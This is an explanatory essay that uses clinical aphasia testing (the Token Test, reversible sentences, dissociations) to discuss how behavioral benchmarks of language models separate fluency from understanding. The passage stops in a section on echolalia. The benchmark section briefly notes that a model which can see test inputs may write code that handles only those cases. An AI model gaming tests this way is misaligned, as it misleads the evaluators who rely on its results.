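# What language disorders reveal about behavioral tests of machine understanding

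## Fluency, understanding and how clinicians separate them

Aphasia is a language impairment caused by brain damage, most often from a stroke. Some people with aphasia speak slowly and in fragments but understand most of what others say. Others speak easily, with normal rhythm and largely normal grammar, but convey little information and understand little of the reply. Clinicians therefore measure fluency (how easily a person produces well-formed speech, whatever its content) separately from comprehension (what the person can be shown to have understood), using tests built for the purpose. Separating the two is also a problem with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write fluently on almost any subject, and researchers disagree about what that fluency is evidence of.

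*Clinical Methods* (1990), a textbook of bedside examination edited by Walker, Hall and Hurst, gives "I cleaned my fingernails with an ice pick" as an example of aphasic speech. The sentence is grammatical, but one noun is wrong. Other patients swap sounds ("Kenry Hissinger") or talk around a missing word ("what you write with" for a pen). Some produce made-up words that could be real ones, such as "tufbei" (Blumstein, 2016, *Psycholinguistic Approaches to the Study of Syndromes and Symptoms of Aphasia*).

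Hearing more speech like this would not show whether the patient understands. A patient who knows exactly what a nail file is may still use the wrong noun for it, and one who no longer follows the conversation at all may produce a correct sentence out of habit. The examiner therefore tests comprehension with tasks that require little or no speech, such as touching his nose, pointing to the chair, or answering yes or no when she names the month. She then asks him to repeat words and sentences and to name a comb, a key and the parts of a watch. Comprehension, repetition and naming can each be impaired while the other two are preserved.

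### The grid of aphasias

The traditional classification takes three of these abilities (fluency, comprehension and repetition) and scores each as good or poor, which yields eight types.

| Type | Speech | Comprehension | Repetition | In a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broca's | nonfluent | fairly good | poor | Effortful, telegraphic speech, mostly nouns and action verbs |
| Transcortical motor | nonfluent | fairly good | good | Little speech of the patient's own, but long sentences come back intact |
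| Global | nonfluent | poor | poor | Almost no language in either direction |
| Mixed transcortical | nonfluent | poor | good | No spontaneous speech; the patient parrots what others say |
| Wernicke's | fluent | poor | poor | A rapid outpouring of words with little content |
| Transcortical sensory | fluent | poor | good | Poor understanding with effortless repetition |
| Conduction | fluent | good | poor | Sound errors that the speaker notices and tries to correct |
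| Anomic | fluent | mostly good | good | Speech short of nouns and action verbs |

The boundaries between types of aphasia are partly arbitrary. In the Western Aphasia Battery, a widely used set of tests, the examiner rates fluency from 0 to 10, and a patient rated 5 or more counts as fluent. *Topological inference on brain networks across subtypes of post-stroke aphasia* points out that this rating is subjective. *Audiovisual integration of speech in a patient with Broca's Aphasia* describes two patients, ML and MK, who had similar scores on most of the battery, including 144 and 134 out of 200 for comprehension. ML's fluency rating was 4 and MK's was 6, so ML was diagnosed with Broca's aphasia and MK with Wernicke's. Yet ML, supposedly the better at understanding, did worse than MK at carrying out sequences of commands (28 against 35 out of 80).

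Recent work treats the types as rough labels for this reason. *Capturing multidimensionality in stroke aphasia* reduces a group of patients' scores to three dimensions: speech sounds, meaning, and general cognitive skill. Every patient has a position on each dimension, and the traditional types are regions of the resulting space, as color names cover regions of a continuous range of hues. *Graded, multidimensional intra- and intergroup variations in primary progressive aphasia and post-stroke aphasia* finds similar dimensions in people whose aphasia comes from a progressive disease. Blumstein still defends the types because damage in different places produces broadly different patterns, but she grants that some patients fit none of them and that a type describes behavior without explaining it. Poor comprehension, for instance, may come from trouble with speech sounds, word meanings or grammar.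 The types are still useful shorthand, but a claim about what a particular person understands has to rest on that person's scores.

### How a battery works

A battery is a fixed set of subtests that every patient takes in the same form. In the Western Aphasia Battery, the comprehension score comes from yes/no questions, matching words to objects and pictures, and following commands. Other subtests cover repetition and naming. A weighted sum of the scores gives the Aphasia Quotient, which is out of 100. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) gives the threshold for normal language as 93.7. The weighting favors spoken difficulties over comprehension, according to *The Aphasia Recovery Cohort, an open-source chronic stroke repository*, so two people with the same total may differ widely in what they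 understand.

Much of the information in a subtest comes from the wrong answers. The test's designers choose each wrong option, called a foil, to attract someone with a particular deficit. In a typical word-to-picture test, the patient hears a word and picks one of four pictures. One of the three foils looks like the target, another has a name that sounds like it, and the third is related in meaning. Each error loses one mark, but someone who hears "pea" and points to a key probably has trouble with sounds, while someone who points to a carrot has heard the word well enough and lost some of what it means.

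Sentence tests need a different kind of foil. Anyone who knows the words "man", "lion" and "kill" can find the right picture for "The man killed the lion" if the alternatives show a kitchen and a bus. Examiners therefore use reversible sentences and include a picture of the lion killing the man, so that knowing the words is not enough to choose correctly. *The Language of Thought is not Language* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2024) reports how two men with severe aphasia, S.A. and G.S., scored on 80 written items of this kind. G.S. got 38 right, which looks like guessing. But he got 32 of the 40 active sentences right and only 6 of the 40 passive ones, and S.A. got 34 and 12. Guessing would have produced about 20 of each. Most likely, both men took the first noun to be the one doing the action, a rule that works for "The man killed the lion" and fails for "The man was killed by the lion". If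 the test had used only active sentences, they would have appeared to understand most of what they read.

A raw score means little unless we know how healthy people score. Test publishers collect norms, the scores of healthy people of various ages, and express a patient's result as its distance from the average for the patient's age group, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely healthy scores spread). *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the same two men, reports that on a test of completing patterns G.S., aged 50, scored 26 out of 30 and S.A., aged 78, scored 25. S.A. did better for his age, scoring 2.3 standard deviations above the mean for his age group, against 1.8 for G.S.

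Clinicians often count a score as impaired when it falls two standard deviations or more below the healthy mean. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2 healthy people in 100 score that low on any one subtest. With ten unrelated subtests, roughly one healthy person in five would fail at least one. A single low score is therefore weak evidence of impairment, so clinicians look for a coherent pattern across subtests.

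### Dissociation and double dissociation

A dissociation, in which a person is impaired in one ability and spared in another, is the most important pattern for separating the two. A single dissociation can mislead, because the failed test may simply have been harder. A double dissociation adds a second person with the reverse pattern, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain both results, because each test would have to be harder than the other. Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia form a double dissociation between fluent speech and comprehension. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly but understand fairly well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but understand poorly, so neither ability can serve as a measure of the other.

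*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues, 2021) shows how researchers establish a dissociation. The study used the same line drawings for two tasks. Each drawing showed two characters in an event that was either plausible (a police officer arresting a criminal) or implausible (the criminal arresting the officer). In the first task, participants judged whether the event was plausible. In the second, they judged whether a sentence under the drawing matched it. The participants were S.A. and P.R., another man with severe aphasia. Each task also had twelve healthy participants of similar age.

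On the plausibility task, healthy people averaged 95.7%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, while S.A. scored 91.0% and P.R. 84.6%. On the sentence-matching task, where guessing gives 50%, healthy people averaged 98.3%, S.A. scored 60.8% and P.R. 46.4%. Both men showed a clear dissociation on a statistical test that compares the gap between a patient's two scores with the gaps in healthy people. Difficulty is an unlikely explanation, even without a patient who shows the reverse pattern, because healthy participants scored slightly higher on sentence matching.

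S.A. is the better example of the two men. He scored within the normal range on the drawings, while P.R. scored 3.0 standard deviations below the mean, which the usual cutoff would count as impaired. P.R.'s case shows that the ability to judge pictured events can survive far better than the ability to read sentences about them, but not that it can survive intact.

The same study included brain scans of healthy adults. Their language areas were more active while they judged the drawings than during a visual task of similar difficulty. Yet S.A. and P.R., who had lost most of those areas, could still judge the drawings. Activity in a brain area during a task therefore does not establish that the task depends on that area.

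### Reasoning with little language

Fluent aphasia shows that people can speak fluently without understanding much. Severe aphasia shows roughly the reverse, since people who have lost most of their language can still think through a problem. Fedorenko and Varley (2016) report in *Language and thought are not the same thing* that some of these people can add and subtract, solve logic problems, think about another person's thoughts, appreciate music and find their way around.

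The arithmetic is the best documented. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men, S.A., P.R. and S.O., with severe loss of grammar. None scored above chance on reversible sentences, spoken or written. The researchers also gave them pairs of subtractions such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59. To get both right, a person has to register which number plays which role, much as he must with the man and the lion in a reversible sentence. The three men got 40, 35 and 37 of 40 such subtractions right. They also got between 43 and 52 of 64 right on expressions with brackets, where calculating straight from left to right gives the wrong answer. Few of their mistakes came from ignoring the brackets (four of S.A.'s, and one and two of the other men's).

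Varley and colleagues called the basic procedures of calculation intact. They tested no healthy comparison group, so they based this claim on high raw scores, and not every score was high. S.O., a former university professor with advanced training in mathematics, got 11 of 20 division problems right. Still, the contrast between the men's calculation and their impaired grammar is hard to dismiss.

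Kean and colleagues (2026) tested logic instead of arithmetic, and they did use comparison groups. Participants saw one list of numbers turn into another and had to work out the rule, such as "add 2 to every number" or "keep only the numbers that do not repeat", by trying it on new lists. S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40. Neither man's score differed reliably from those of healthy people on a statistical test for comparing one patient with a control group. That test can miss modest deficits, so the men's pattern-completion scores, which were well above average for their ages, are the stronger evidence. G.S. could also explain some of his rules with drawings.

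These three studies share participants. S.A.'s initials, age and medical history match across all three, and P.R.'s match across two, so the evidence from arithmetic, pictures and logic rests on four men. The men had not lost all language. S.A., S.O. and P.R. each matched at least 57 of 66 words to the right picture, both when the words were spoken and when they were written. They lacked grammar, so the studies show more clearly that people can reason without grammar than that they can reason without words.

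Results from larger groups are less encouraging. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game-Based Approach to Re-Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* cites extensive research in which a high proportion of people with aphasia have substantial trouble with numbers. Baldo and colleagues asked 37 stroke patients with aphasia and 23 without it to arrange pictures into a story, a task that requires no speech. The patients with aphasia averaged 35% of the available points, and those without it averaged 61%. Lower scores were associated with poorer comprehension and repetition, but not reliably with poorer fluency or naming. The researchers concluded that language supports complex reasoning, perhaps through inner speech.

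Kean and colleagues reply that strokes do not follow functional boundaries. Areas for language and reasoning lie close together, so a large stroke damages both, and the two abilities decline together even if neither needs the other. Baldo and colleagues did adjust for the size of the damage, but size is a poor guide to which neighboring areas were affected. The association was also weak (a correlation of 0.27 with comprehension), and by the age norms only about 14% of the people with aphasia were impaired on the story task. One clear case of spared reasoning is enough to refute the claim that an adult must have working grammar to reason, but it cannot show how often reasoning is spared, for which the group studies are a better guide.

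These cases also do not show that reasoning could have developed without language. Baldo and colleagues also tested "Chelsea", a woman whose deafness went unaddressed until she was 32 and who had no language before then. She did well on several visual and spatial tasks but poorly on those that required reasoning. Varley and Kean both restrict their conclusions to the mature brain.

The evidence on understanding other people's beliefs is similar. In a typical false-belief test, someone sees an object put in one box and leaves the room before it is moved to another, and the participant has to work out where that person will look. A few small studies have found people with severe aphasia who pass wordless versions. *Theory of Mind Deficits in People with Post-Stroke Aphasia*, from Boston University's Center for Brain Recovery, tested 44 people and found that 22% were impaired on one such task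 and 36% on another, with no significant link to the severity of their aphasia. Most of them had mild symptoms, so the study provides little evidence about severe aphasia. By contrast, *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* found that among 14 people with a progressive disease, the ability to produce grammar was the main predictor of success. The disease may be damaging several abilities at once, so this result is open to the same objection as the stroke correlations.

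### Language models and two kinds of competence

A language model learns to write by predicting text. Its developers collect an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and break it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. A training program then adjusts the model's numerical settings, called weights, to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. The program repeats this across the whole collection. Developers then train the model further on human judgments of its answers and, in recent systems, on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

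The first stage alone is enough to produce good grammar. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) compares how successive systems finish the sentence "The meaning of life is". A simple word-sequence model trained on *Moby-Dick* continues with "gulped and gone". GPT-2, from 2019, writes grammatical sentences that do not quite make sense, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 write paragraphs that a person might have written. The fluency of leading models is now evident without a test.

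Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities. A speaker who has it says "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" despite the singular "bedroom" next to the verb, and accepts "a beautiful five days" but not "a days". Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, a grasp of the situation and a sense of what other people think. The distinction is based on evidence about human brains, including evidence from patients with severe aphasia, and it leaves open whether the two competences are separate inside a model.

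The distinction guards against two mistakes. One is inferring good thinking from good language, which usually works with people because nearly everyone we hear speaking fluently also thinks. The other is concluding that a model that reasons badly must also be a poor model of language. Mahowald and colleagues judged in 2024 that models were near human level in formal competence in English and patchy in functional competence. Their judgment about functional competence describes an earlier generation of systems, and later ones reason much better, but the definitions of the two competences do not depend on that judgment.

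A world model, a part of functional competence that comes up repeatedly in the debate about machines, is an internal representation of the state of some domain and how it changes, which a system uses to answer and to act. Suppose someone reads that Maria put her keys in a blue box and that Tom then carried the box out to the car. Asked where the keys are, the reader says "in the car". The text never states this, but she can work it out because she has kept track of the keys, the box and the move. A language model will give the same answer. It may have tracked them in a similar way, or it may have learned from many similar stories that the last place mentioned is usually the right answer. A story in which Tom takes the keys out before he carries off the box would begin to distinguish these explanations, much as the passive sentences did for S.A. and G.S.

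## Wernicke's aphasia and comprehension tests that remove context

Wernicke's aphasia is the fluent aphasia in which comprehension and repetition are both poor. The German physician Carl Wernicke described it in 1874. The usual cause is a stroke in the rear of the temporal lobe, in the half of the brain that handles language (the left half, in almost all right-handed people). According to StatPearls (2024), a medical reference work, the speech is hard to follow because many words are wrong, such as "watch" or "dock" for "clock". Some patients use vague words like "thing" and "stuff" instead. In severe cases, invented words replace so many real ones that the speech conveys almost nothing. Reading is usually impaired too, and some patients write as easily as they speak, with the same odd word choices.

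People with this aphasia often do not notice that anything is wrong. In his memoir, *Ennio De Renzi*, the neurologist De Renzi recalls his amazement at a woman who firmly believed she was communicating while her speech meant nothing. According to StatPearls, patients who cannot understand speech cannot understand their own, so they miss their own mistakes. This explanation is probably incomplete, because some patients do notice their errors when they hear a recording of themselves, and a recording should be no easier to understand than live speech. Perhaps the effort of speaking leaves too little attention for listening.

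Whatever the cause, a patient's assurance that he understands is poor evidence that he does. Other people can miss the problem too. Many of these patients don't have the weakness on one side of the body that often accompanies Broca's aphasia, and in some the problem is noticed only during a hospital stay for something else.

### How conversation hides the loss

A patient who understands few words can still appear to follow a conversation. Suppose a nurse brings in a tray at noon, smiles, and asks, "Are you ready for lunch?" The patient can tell from the tray, the hour and her rising tone that this is a friendly question about food, and a nod with a few fluent words will pass for an answer. He might well have nodded too if she had asked in the same tone whether he had already eaten.

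Sentences provide similar help. *Semantic and Syntactic Processes in Aphasia* (Caramazza and Berndt, 1978) gives the example of someone who hears "The boys are coming tomorrow" and takes in only "boy come tomorrow". He has lost the grammar but still has the message, and he can usually tell from the situation which boys are meant. The paper uses this example to explain why people with Broca's aphasia seem to understand so well, but the same reasoning applies to anyone who catches some of the words and can guess the rest.

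Bedside examination removes some of this help. StatPearls recommends starting with commands such as "close your eyes" and moving on to "touch your right ear with your left hand". The second is much harder to guess, because a patient who catches only "ear" and "hand" must choose among four combinations, and the requested one is not the most natural movement. But a few such commands provide only weak evidence of comprehension, and examiners can give the answer away with a glance or a gesture.

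### The Token Test

De Renzi wanted a test in which patients had only the words to rely on. He got the idea from a paper by the psychologist George Miller on redundancy, the surplus information that lets a listener recover a sentence after missing part of it. In "She poured the coffee into a cup", the last word adds little because the listener can almost guess it from "poured" and "coffee". De Renzi and his colleague Luigi Vignolo set out to write commands in which no word helps the listener guess another, and they published the result in 1962 as the Token Test.

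*Normal Adult Performance on the Token Test* (Zimmerman, 1979) lists the kinds of help the test was designed to exclude: the situation, the roles of clinician and patient, the surrounding talk, and the way speakers repeat themselves in different words. The commands were also meant to be ones any healthy adult could remember, with vocabulary so simple that intelligence and education would hardly matter.

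The test uses 20 flat tokens, one for every combination of shape (circle or rectangle), size (large or small) and color (red, blue, green, yellow or white). The original version has 61 commands in five parts.

| Part | Tokens on the table | Example | Commands | Words that matter in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 large | Pick up the yellow rectangle | 10 | 2 |
| II | all 20 | Pick up the small white circle | 10 | 3 |
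| III | 10 large | Pick up the red circle and the green rectangle | 10 | 4 |
| IV | all 20 | Pick up the white large circle and the small green rectangle | 10 | 6 |
| V | 10 large | Put the red circle between the yellow rectangle and the green rectangle | 21 | 4 to 8 |

The verb stays the same through the first four parts, so the patient can ignore it, but every word for a color, shape or size matters. The patient can't guess these words from general knowledge or habit, because circles are no more likely than rectangles to be red and people don't routinely pick up small white circles. De Renzi and Vignolo gave a point for each essential word, for a total of about 278 by Zimmerman's estimate. In Part V the small words matter too. For example, a patient who misses "except" in a later version's command "Touch all the circles except for the green one" may touch the green circle.

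The odds of guessing correctly show how much each word contributes. If all 20 tokens are on the table and the command is "touch the small yellow circle", a patient who doesn't understand "small", "yellow" or "circle" has a 1 in 20 chance of touching the right one. If he understands only "circle", ten tokens remain and his chance is 1 in 10. If he also understands "yellow", two remain and his chance is 1 in 2.

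That last patient shows why the test needs many commands. He misses a third of the description and still gets half the commands right, so a single success is weak evidence that he understood the whole command. Over ten such commands he would average five correct, and he would get all ten right about one time in a thousand. His mistakes would always be tokens of the right color and shape but the wrong size. When a command names two tokens, as in Part IV, missing both size words lowers his chance of getting it right to 1 in 4.

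The patient answers by touching or moving tokens, and the examiner records what he did. Spoken replies do not count toward the score, however long or confident, so a patient who can barely speak can still get full marks. This makes the test suitable for both fluent and nonfluent patients, whose conversation would give very different impressions of what they understand.

However, a patient can understand an instruction and still fail to carry it out. Some strokes cause apraxia, a difficulty in carrying out gestures that does not come from weakness. De Renzi describes an early study that found it in 20 of 41 patients with damage to the left side of the brain and in none of 42 with damage to the right. When he studied apraxia himself, he had patients copy gestures instead of following spoken instructions, so that poor comprehension would not look like apraxia. On the Token Test, apraxia could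 look like poor comprehension, though touching a token is about as simple as a gesture can be.

### How well the test finds aphasia

The first results came from 19 patients who had never shown any difficulty in ordinary conversation. De Renzi and Vignolo reported clear disturbances of comprehension in all of them. Thirteen had aphasia that seemed to affect only their speech, and six were recovering from an aphasia that had affected comprehension. Zimmerman notes that they published no detailed scores, but four years later François Boller and Vignolo found low scores in 87% of the patients with aphasia whose comprehension had at first seemed intact. The traditional classification's description of comprehension in Broca's aphasia as "fairly good" therefore depends partly on how thoroughly the examiner tests it.

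De Renzi had learned from an earlier study to check how healthy people perform. He and Vignolo had tested whether people with aphasia could understand mimed actions. When the American psychologist Arthur Benton asked how healthy people did on the same task, they had not checked, because of what De Renzi calls the "naive assumption" that healthy people would make no mistakes. Healthy people do make mistakes on the Token Test. Zimmerman reproduces figures from Bernt Orgass and Klaus Poeck in which 27 of 34 healthy adults made at least two errors.

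*Tester för att utreda afasi* (2014), from SBU, Sweden's agency for assessing health technology, summarizes 22 studies of the test and quotes each study's own conclusions, which makes it a useful guide to how much the studies can support. Orgass and Poeck found in 1966 that a cutoff of 11 errors identified 84% of people with aphasia and wrongly included 4% of those without it. In a new sample in 1973, the best cutoff was 23 errors, which identified 91% of people with aphasia and wrongly included 5% of people who had brain damage but no aphasia. These figures probably overstate the test's accuracy, because in each case the researchers chose the cutoff and measured its success on the same people. Orgass and Poeck acknowledged this about their own figures. A Dutch study misclassified only 4% of patients with aphasia but 15% of those without it.

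Another weakness is that many of the studies do not report which test was used to make the diagnosis, so a reader cannot tell what the Token Test results agreed with. SBU did not assess the quality of the studies.

Clinicians now often use a version with 36 commands that De Renzi and Pietro Faglioni published in 1978. It missed 14 of 200 people with aphasia. Trisakdipol, Makarabhirom and Sillabutra (2025) explain in *Validity and reliability of the Thai Shortened Token Test* that the changes included replacing rectangles with squares, and replacing blue with black because some people confuse blue with green. A correct response earns one point. In the first five parts, a response that is correct only after the examiner repeats the command earns half a point.

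The short version separates groups much better than it separates individuals. In *Psychometric Properties of the Token Test* (2019), Akinina, Buivolova and colleagues gave a tablet version to 109 healthy Russian speakers, who averaged 34.8 out of 36, and to 67 people with aphasia, who averaged 19.3. But the lowest healthy score was 27, and at least one person with aphasia scored the full 36. In the Thai study, 12 healthy people averaged 33.0 and 12 people with mild or moderate aphasia averaged 21.9, with a best score of 33.

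Healthy people score so close to the maximum that their scores cannot be used to rank them. Akinina and colleagues tested 20 healthy people twice, two weeks apart, and found no reliable correlation between the two sets of scores, which they attributed to this ceiling effect. A test that almost everyone passes can detect a deficit, but small differences between scores near the maximum are mostly noise.

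### What else a low score can mean

To carry out a command from Part IV, the patient must remember six describing words while searching the table, so limited short-term memory may well explain failures. *Perceptual and linguistic factors in the language impairment of developmental dysphasics* (1975) reports on 12 children with a developmental language impairment and 12 without one. Neither group made errors at the start, but both made more as the memory load increased. The more complex grammar of Part V did not worsen their performance further.

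Basagni, Pancani and colleagues (2022), in *Extra-Linguistic Cognitive Functions Involved in the Token Test*, examined whether other cognitive abilities affect scores in 37 people with right-sided strokes and no aphasia on a standard stroke scale. Ten of them made more than 11 errors on the 50-command version, mostly in Parts IV and V, while only 5% of healthy people make that many. Patients who could repeat longer strings of digits made fewer errors in those two parts (correlations of about −0.4), and those with better planning and mental flexibility made fewer in Part V. The study was small, and one item on a stroke scale could miss a mild aphasia. The results also conflict with Boller and Vignolo's finding that patients with right-sided damage did as well as healthy people. Basagni and colleagues also cite a large study of veterans with brain injuries that found no link between digit span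 and Token Test performance. Limited memory is therefore a plausible cause of some failures, but how many is uncertain.

Age may also affect scores. Zimmerman tested 60 healthy adults, and those aged 75 to 84 scored lower than the younger groups. Their scores were not reliably related to how well they could repeat sentences, so she suspected poorer hearing and chronic illness more than memory. Older people also scored lower in Akinina and colleagues' study, but they had less experience with tablets, and the analysis could not separate the effect of age from that of tablet experience.

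A pass on the Token Test is therefore easier to interpret than a failure. To carry out most of Part IV, a person must hear the words, know what they mean, remember them and act on them. A failure may come from trouble with any of these, and the examiner needs further tests to find out which. A person who fails may still have some knowledge of words, since some people with Wernicke's aphasia respond faster to a word when it follows a related one.

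### Paired questions and reversible sentences

Yes-or-no questions require little speech or memory, and StatPearls recommends them for talking with people who have Wernicke's aphasia. Their weakness as a test is that a patient who always says yes gets half of them right if half the correct answers are yes. Some patients lean toward yes out of politeness or because it keeps the conversation moving.

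Examiners deal with this by asking questions in pairs with opposite answers, such as "Does a stone sink in water?" and "Does a cork sink in water?", and giving credit only when both answers are right. The two questions need not be asked consecutively. A patient who always says yes scores zero, and one who answers at random gets about a quarter of the pairs right. Suppose another patient knows the answers to half of the pairs and says yes to everything else. He gets 75% of the individual questions right but only 50% of the pairs, which is the proportion he knows.

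Pairing removes the bias toward yes, but general knowledge can still help. Someone who catches only "cork", "sink" and "water" can answer correctly without understanding how the words relate to each other. Reversible sentences, such as those about the man and the lion that S.A. and G.S. read, remove that help as well.

In *Dissociation of Algorithmic and Heuristic Processes in Language Comprehension*, Caramazza and Zurif (1976) tested this contrast by reading 32 sentences to five men with Broca's aphasia, five with conduction aphasia, five with Wernicke's aphasia, and five hospital patients without brain disease. After each sentence, the listener chose between two pictures. In "The apple that the boy is eating is red", a listener can tell from the words alone who is eating what. In "The cat that the dog is biting is black", either animal could be biting the other. Other sentences described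 unlikely events, such as "The dog that the man is biting is black", so a listener who relies on what usually happens will choose the wrong picture. Eight simple sentences were included for comparison.

The wrong pictures were as important as the sentences. For a sentence about a dog chasing a brown cat, a wrong picture might show a black cat, or a dog biting the cat. A listener who knew the words could reject either picture. Only one kind of wrong picture, a cat chasing a brown dog, required the listener to work out who was doing what.

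The men with Broca's and conduction aphasia chose correctly 83% to 92% of the time when the wrong picture changed a word. When the wrong picture reversed the roles, they were right about 90% of the time on sentences like the one about the apple, but did no better than chance on reversible and unlikely sentences. Each patient heard only two sentences of each type with each kind of wrong picture, so 90% means about nine right out of a group's ten answers, and chance means about five. But both groups showed the same drop on both of these sentence types, which makes a fluke less likely.

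The men with Wernicke's aphasia did fairly well overall, but neither the grammar nor the plausibility of the sentences clearly affected their performance, and Caramazza and Zurif called the pattern uninterpretable. They suspected they had selected unusually mild cases, because everyone in the study had to understand the instructions. Any comprehension test with spoken instructions risks excluding the people with the worst comprehension.

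The study persuaded many researchers that people with Broca's aphasia have lost grammar in listening as well as in speaking. Later evidence went against this. Some of these patients could reliably judge whether sentences were grammatical. Matchin, Basilakos and colleagues (2021), in *Grammatical Parallelism in Aphasia Revisited*, then examined 218 people with left-sided strokes, using commands from the Western Aphasia Battery such as "Point with the pen to the book" and "Point to the pen with the book". After adjusting for how well each person understood single words, they linked poor scores to damage in the temporal lobe rather than in the frontal areas typical of Broca's aphasia. In a subset of 53, poor scores were associated with the garbled grammar of fluent aphasia rather than with the sparse grammar of Broca's. The two sides disagree about which patients have trouble with grammar and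 why, but both accept that a test of grammar needs sentences whose meaning cannot be guessed from the words alone.

### The same designs for language models

A typed question has no tone of voice or gesture, but a language model can still get help from its familiarity with similar texts. That familiarity could also have produced the right answer about Maria's keys. Some researchers have compared models' internal activity with brain activity in Wernicke's aphasia, but a test of what a model can do has to remove the help from familiar texts first.

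EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge), which Anna Ivanova and colleagues released in 2024, combines the logic of paired questions with that of reversible sentences. In one item, a piano is in front of a person named Ali, who turns left in one version and right in the other. The piano is to Ali's right after the left turn and to Ali's left after the right turn, and neither of these conclusions is more likely by itself. The researchers checked whether a model assigned each conclusion a higher probability after the turn that made it true. A model that simply preferred "right" to "left" would score 50%, the same as guessing.

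The core set has 4,374 items covering 11 areas of everyday knowledge, including social interactions, materials and spatial relations. People scored about 95%, and the best of 20 freely downloadable models scored about 80%. The models did better on social situations than on spatial ones. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so these scores are out of date. The design is still useful, but once models reach the human level it will no longer distinguish between good performers, the same problem the Token Test has with healthy people.

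Tests of state tracking are closer to the Token Test. Suppose box A holds a ring, box B a stamp and box C a coin. Someone swaps the contents of A and B, then the contents of B and C. The ring is now in C. A reader who misses the first swap will think it is still in A, and one who misses the second will think it is in B. The answer depends on both swaps, and nothing about rings makes one box more likely than another. The tester can add as many boxes and swaps as she likes.

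Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster used a larger version of this task in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023), with seven boxes and a series of instructions that added, removed or moved objects. They calculated separate scores for boxes whose contents had changed and boxes that no instruction had touched. A model can answer correctly about an untouched box by copying the opening description, and some models did well only on those boxes. The GPT-3.5 models, which had been trained on a large amount of computer code, could also follow many of the changes. An overall score would have hidden this difference, much as a test with only active sentences would have made S.A. and G.S. seem to understand more than they did.

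State tracking also has a counterpart to the memory problem. A model that must answer immediately can do only limited computation before its first word, and a long series of swaps may require more. Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can record where everything is after each swap. If a model succeeds with such notes and fails without them, the failure reflects the test conditions more than an inability to follow the changes. A tester should therefore report whether the model could take notes, just as a clinician would want to know whether a patient had the command in writing.

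Sentences like "The dog that the man is biting is black" also have a counterpart in tests of chatbots. In a well-known riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who sees the boy says, "I can't operate, he's my son." The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Testers changed the riddle to state that the surgeon was the boy's father, and some leading chatbots of 2024 still answered "his mother". They answered the familiar riddle instead of the one they were given. One such error does not show that a model never follows what it reads, just as chance scores on unlikely sentences did not show that Caramazza and Zurif's patients understood nothing. A fair test needs many new sentences of this kind, along with ordinary versions of the same sentences so that a model cannot pass by always giving the surprising answer.

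### Scoring an act or a checked result

Developers now connect language models to software that carries out the models' instructions, so testers can score what happened instead of what the model wrote. τ-bench, a 2024 test from the software company Sierra, puts a model in the role of a customer-service agent that can change a simulated shop's or airline's records. After the conversation, a program compares the records with what they should be. A model that says it has canceled an order fails if the order is still active.

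τ-bench also measures how often a model succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same task. In the original study GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt, and in the shop it succeeded eight times out of eight on fewer than a quarter. Those scores are long out of date, but repetition is as useful here as it is in the Token Test, where each part has at least ten commands, because it separates a dependable ability from a lucky attempt.

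Testers can run a similar check on a program written by a model, using automatic tests to compare its output with the right answer for many different inputs. Passing depends heavily on which inputs the testers choose. If the model can see them in advance, it may write a program that handles only those cases, much as a patient could pass by learning which token the examiner will ask for next. Testers guard against this by keeping some inputs hidden.

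The strictest check is for mathematical proofs. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes each step in a formal language, and a small program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Fluent prose doesn't help, and one wrong symbol can be enough for rejection. Models now pass this check with research mathematics, and they can't be doing so by guessing, because the chance of producing a long valid proof at random is negligible. A human reader still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, since the program will accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

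A checked result also shows less than the Token Test does about how the answer was produced. A patient gets one attempt at each command, or a second for half credit, and his errors can reveal which word he missed. A system may make thousands of attempts at a proof and submit only the one that passes, and that proof doesn't show how many attempts failed. It establishes that the whole system, including its search and checker, can solve the problem. To find out what the model contributed, a tester also needs to know how many attempts it made and what the failed ones looked like.

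A proof problem and a Token Test command both include everything needed for the answer. The question about the piano in front of Ali doesn't, because the text never states that turning left puts the piano on the right. A model that can prove difficult theorems has shown that it can reason within stated rules. It probably also gets such simple spatial questions right, but its proofs aren't evidence of that, so a tester has to ask it those questions directly.

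## Echolalia: repetition with and without understanding

Echolalia is the repetition of another speaker's words, immediately or later. A parent asks "Do you want some juice?" and the child says "Want some juice?" Most toddlers do this while learning to talk. McFayden, Kennison and Bowers (2022), in *Echolalia from a transdiagnostic perspective*, found reports of it in autism, aphasia, Tourette's syndrome, dementia and schizophrenia, and also in healthy people who are tired or inattentive. Unlike people with Wernicke's aphasia, who produce plenty of their own speech but repeat poorly, an echolalic speaker may repeat perfectly and say little else. A listener then has mostly repeated words from which to judge what the speaker has understood.

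### A woman who could finish the phrase

In 1968 the neurologists Norman Geschwind, Fred Quadfasel and José Segarra described a woman who had survived carbon monoxide poisoning with severe brain damage. According to Harry Whitaker, in *Brain Damage and Phonological Organization*, she never started a conversation, did not answer questions and gave no sign of understanding speech. Yet she could still say some greetings, repeated what she heard with clear pronunciation, and finished songs and proverbs when someone gave her the first line. When told "Ask me no questions", she replied "I'll tell you no lies". She also learned songs from the radio that were written after she fell ill.

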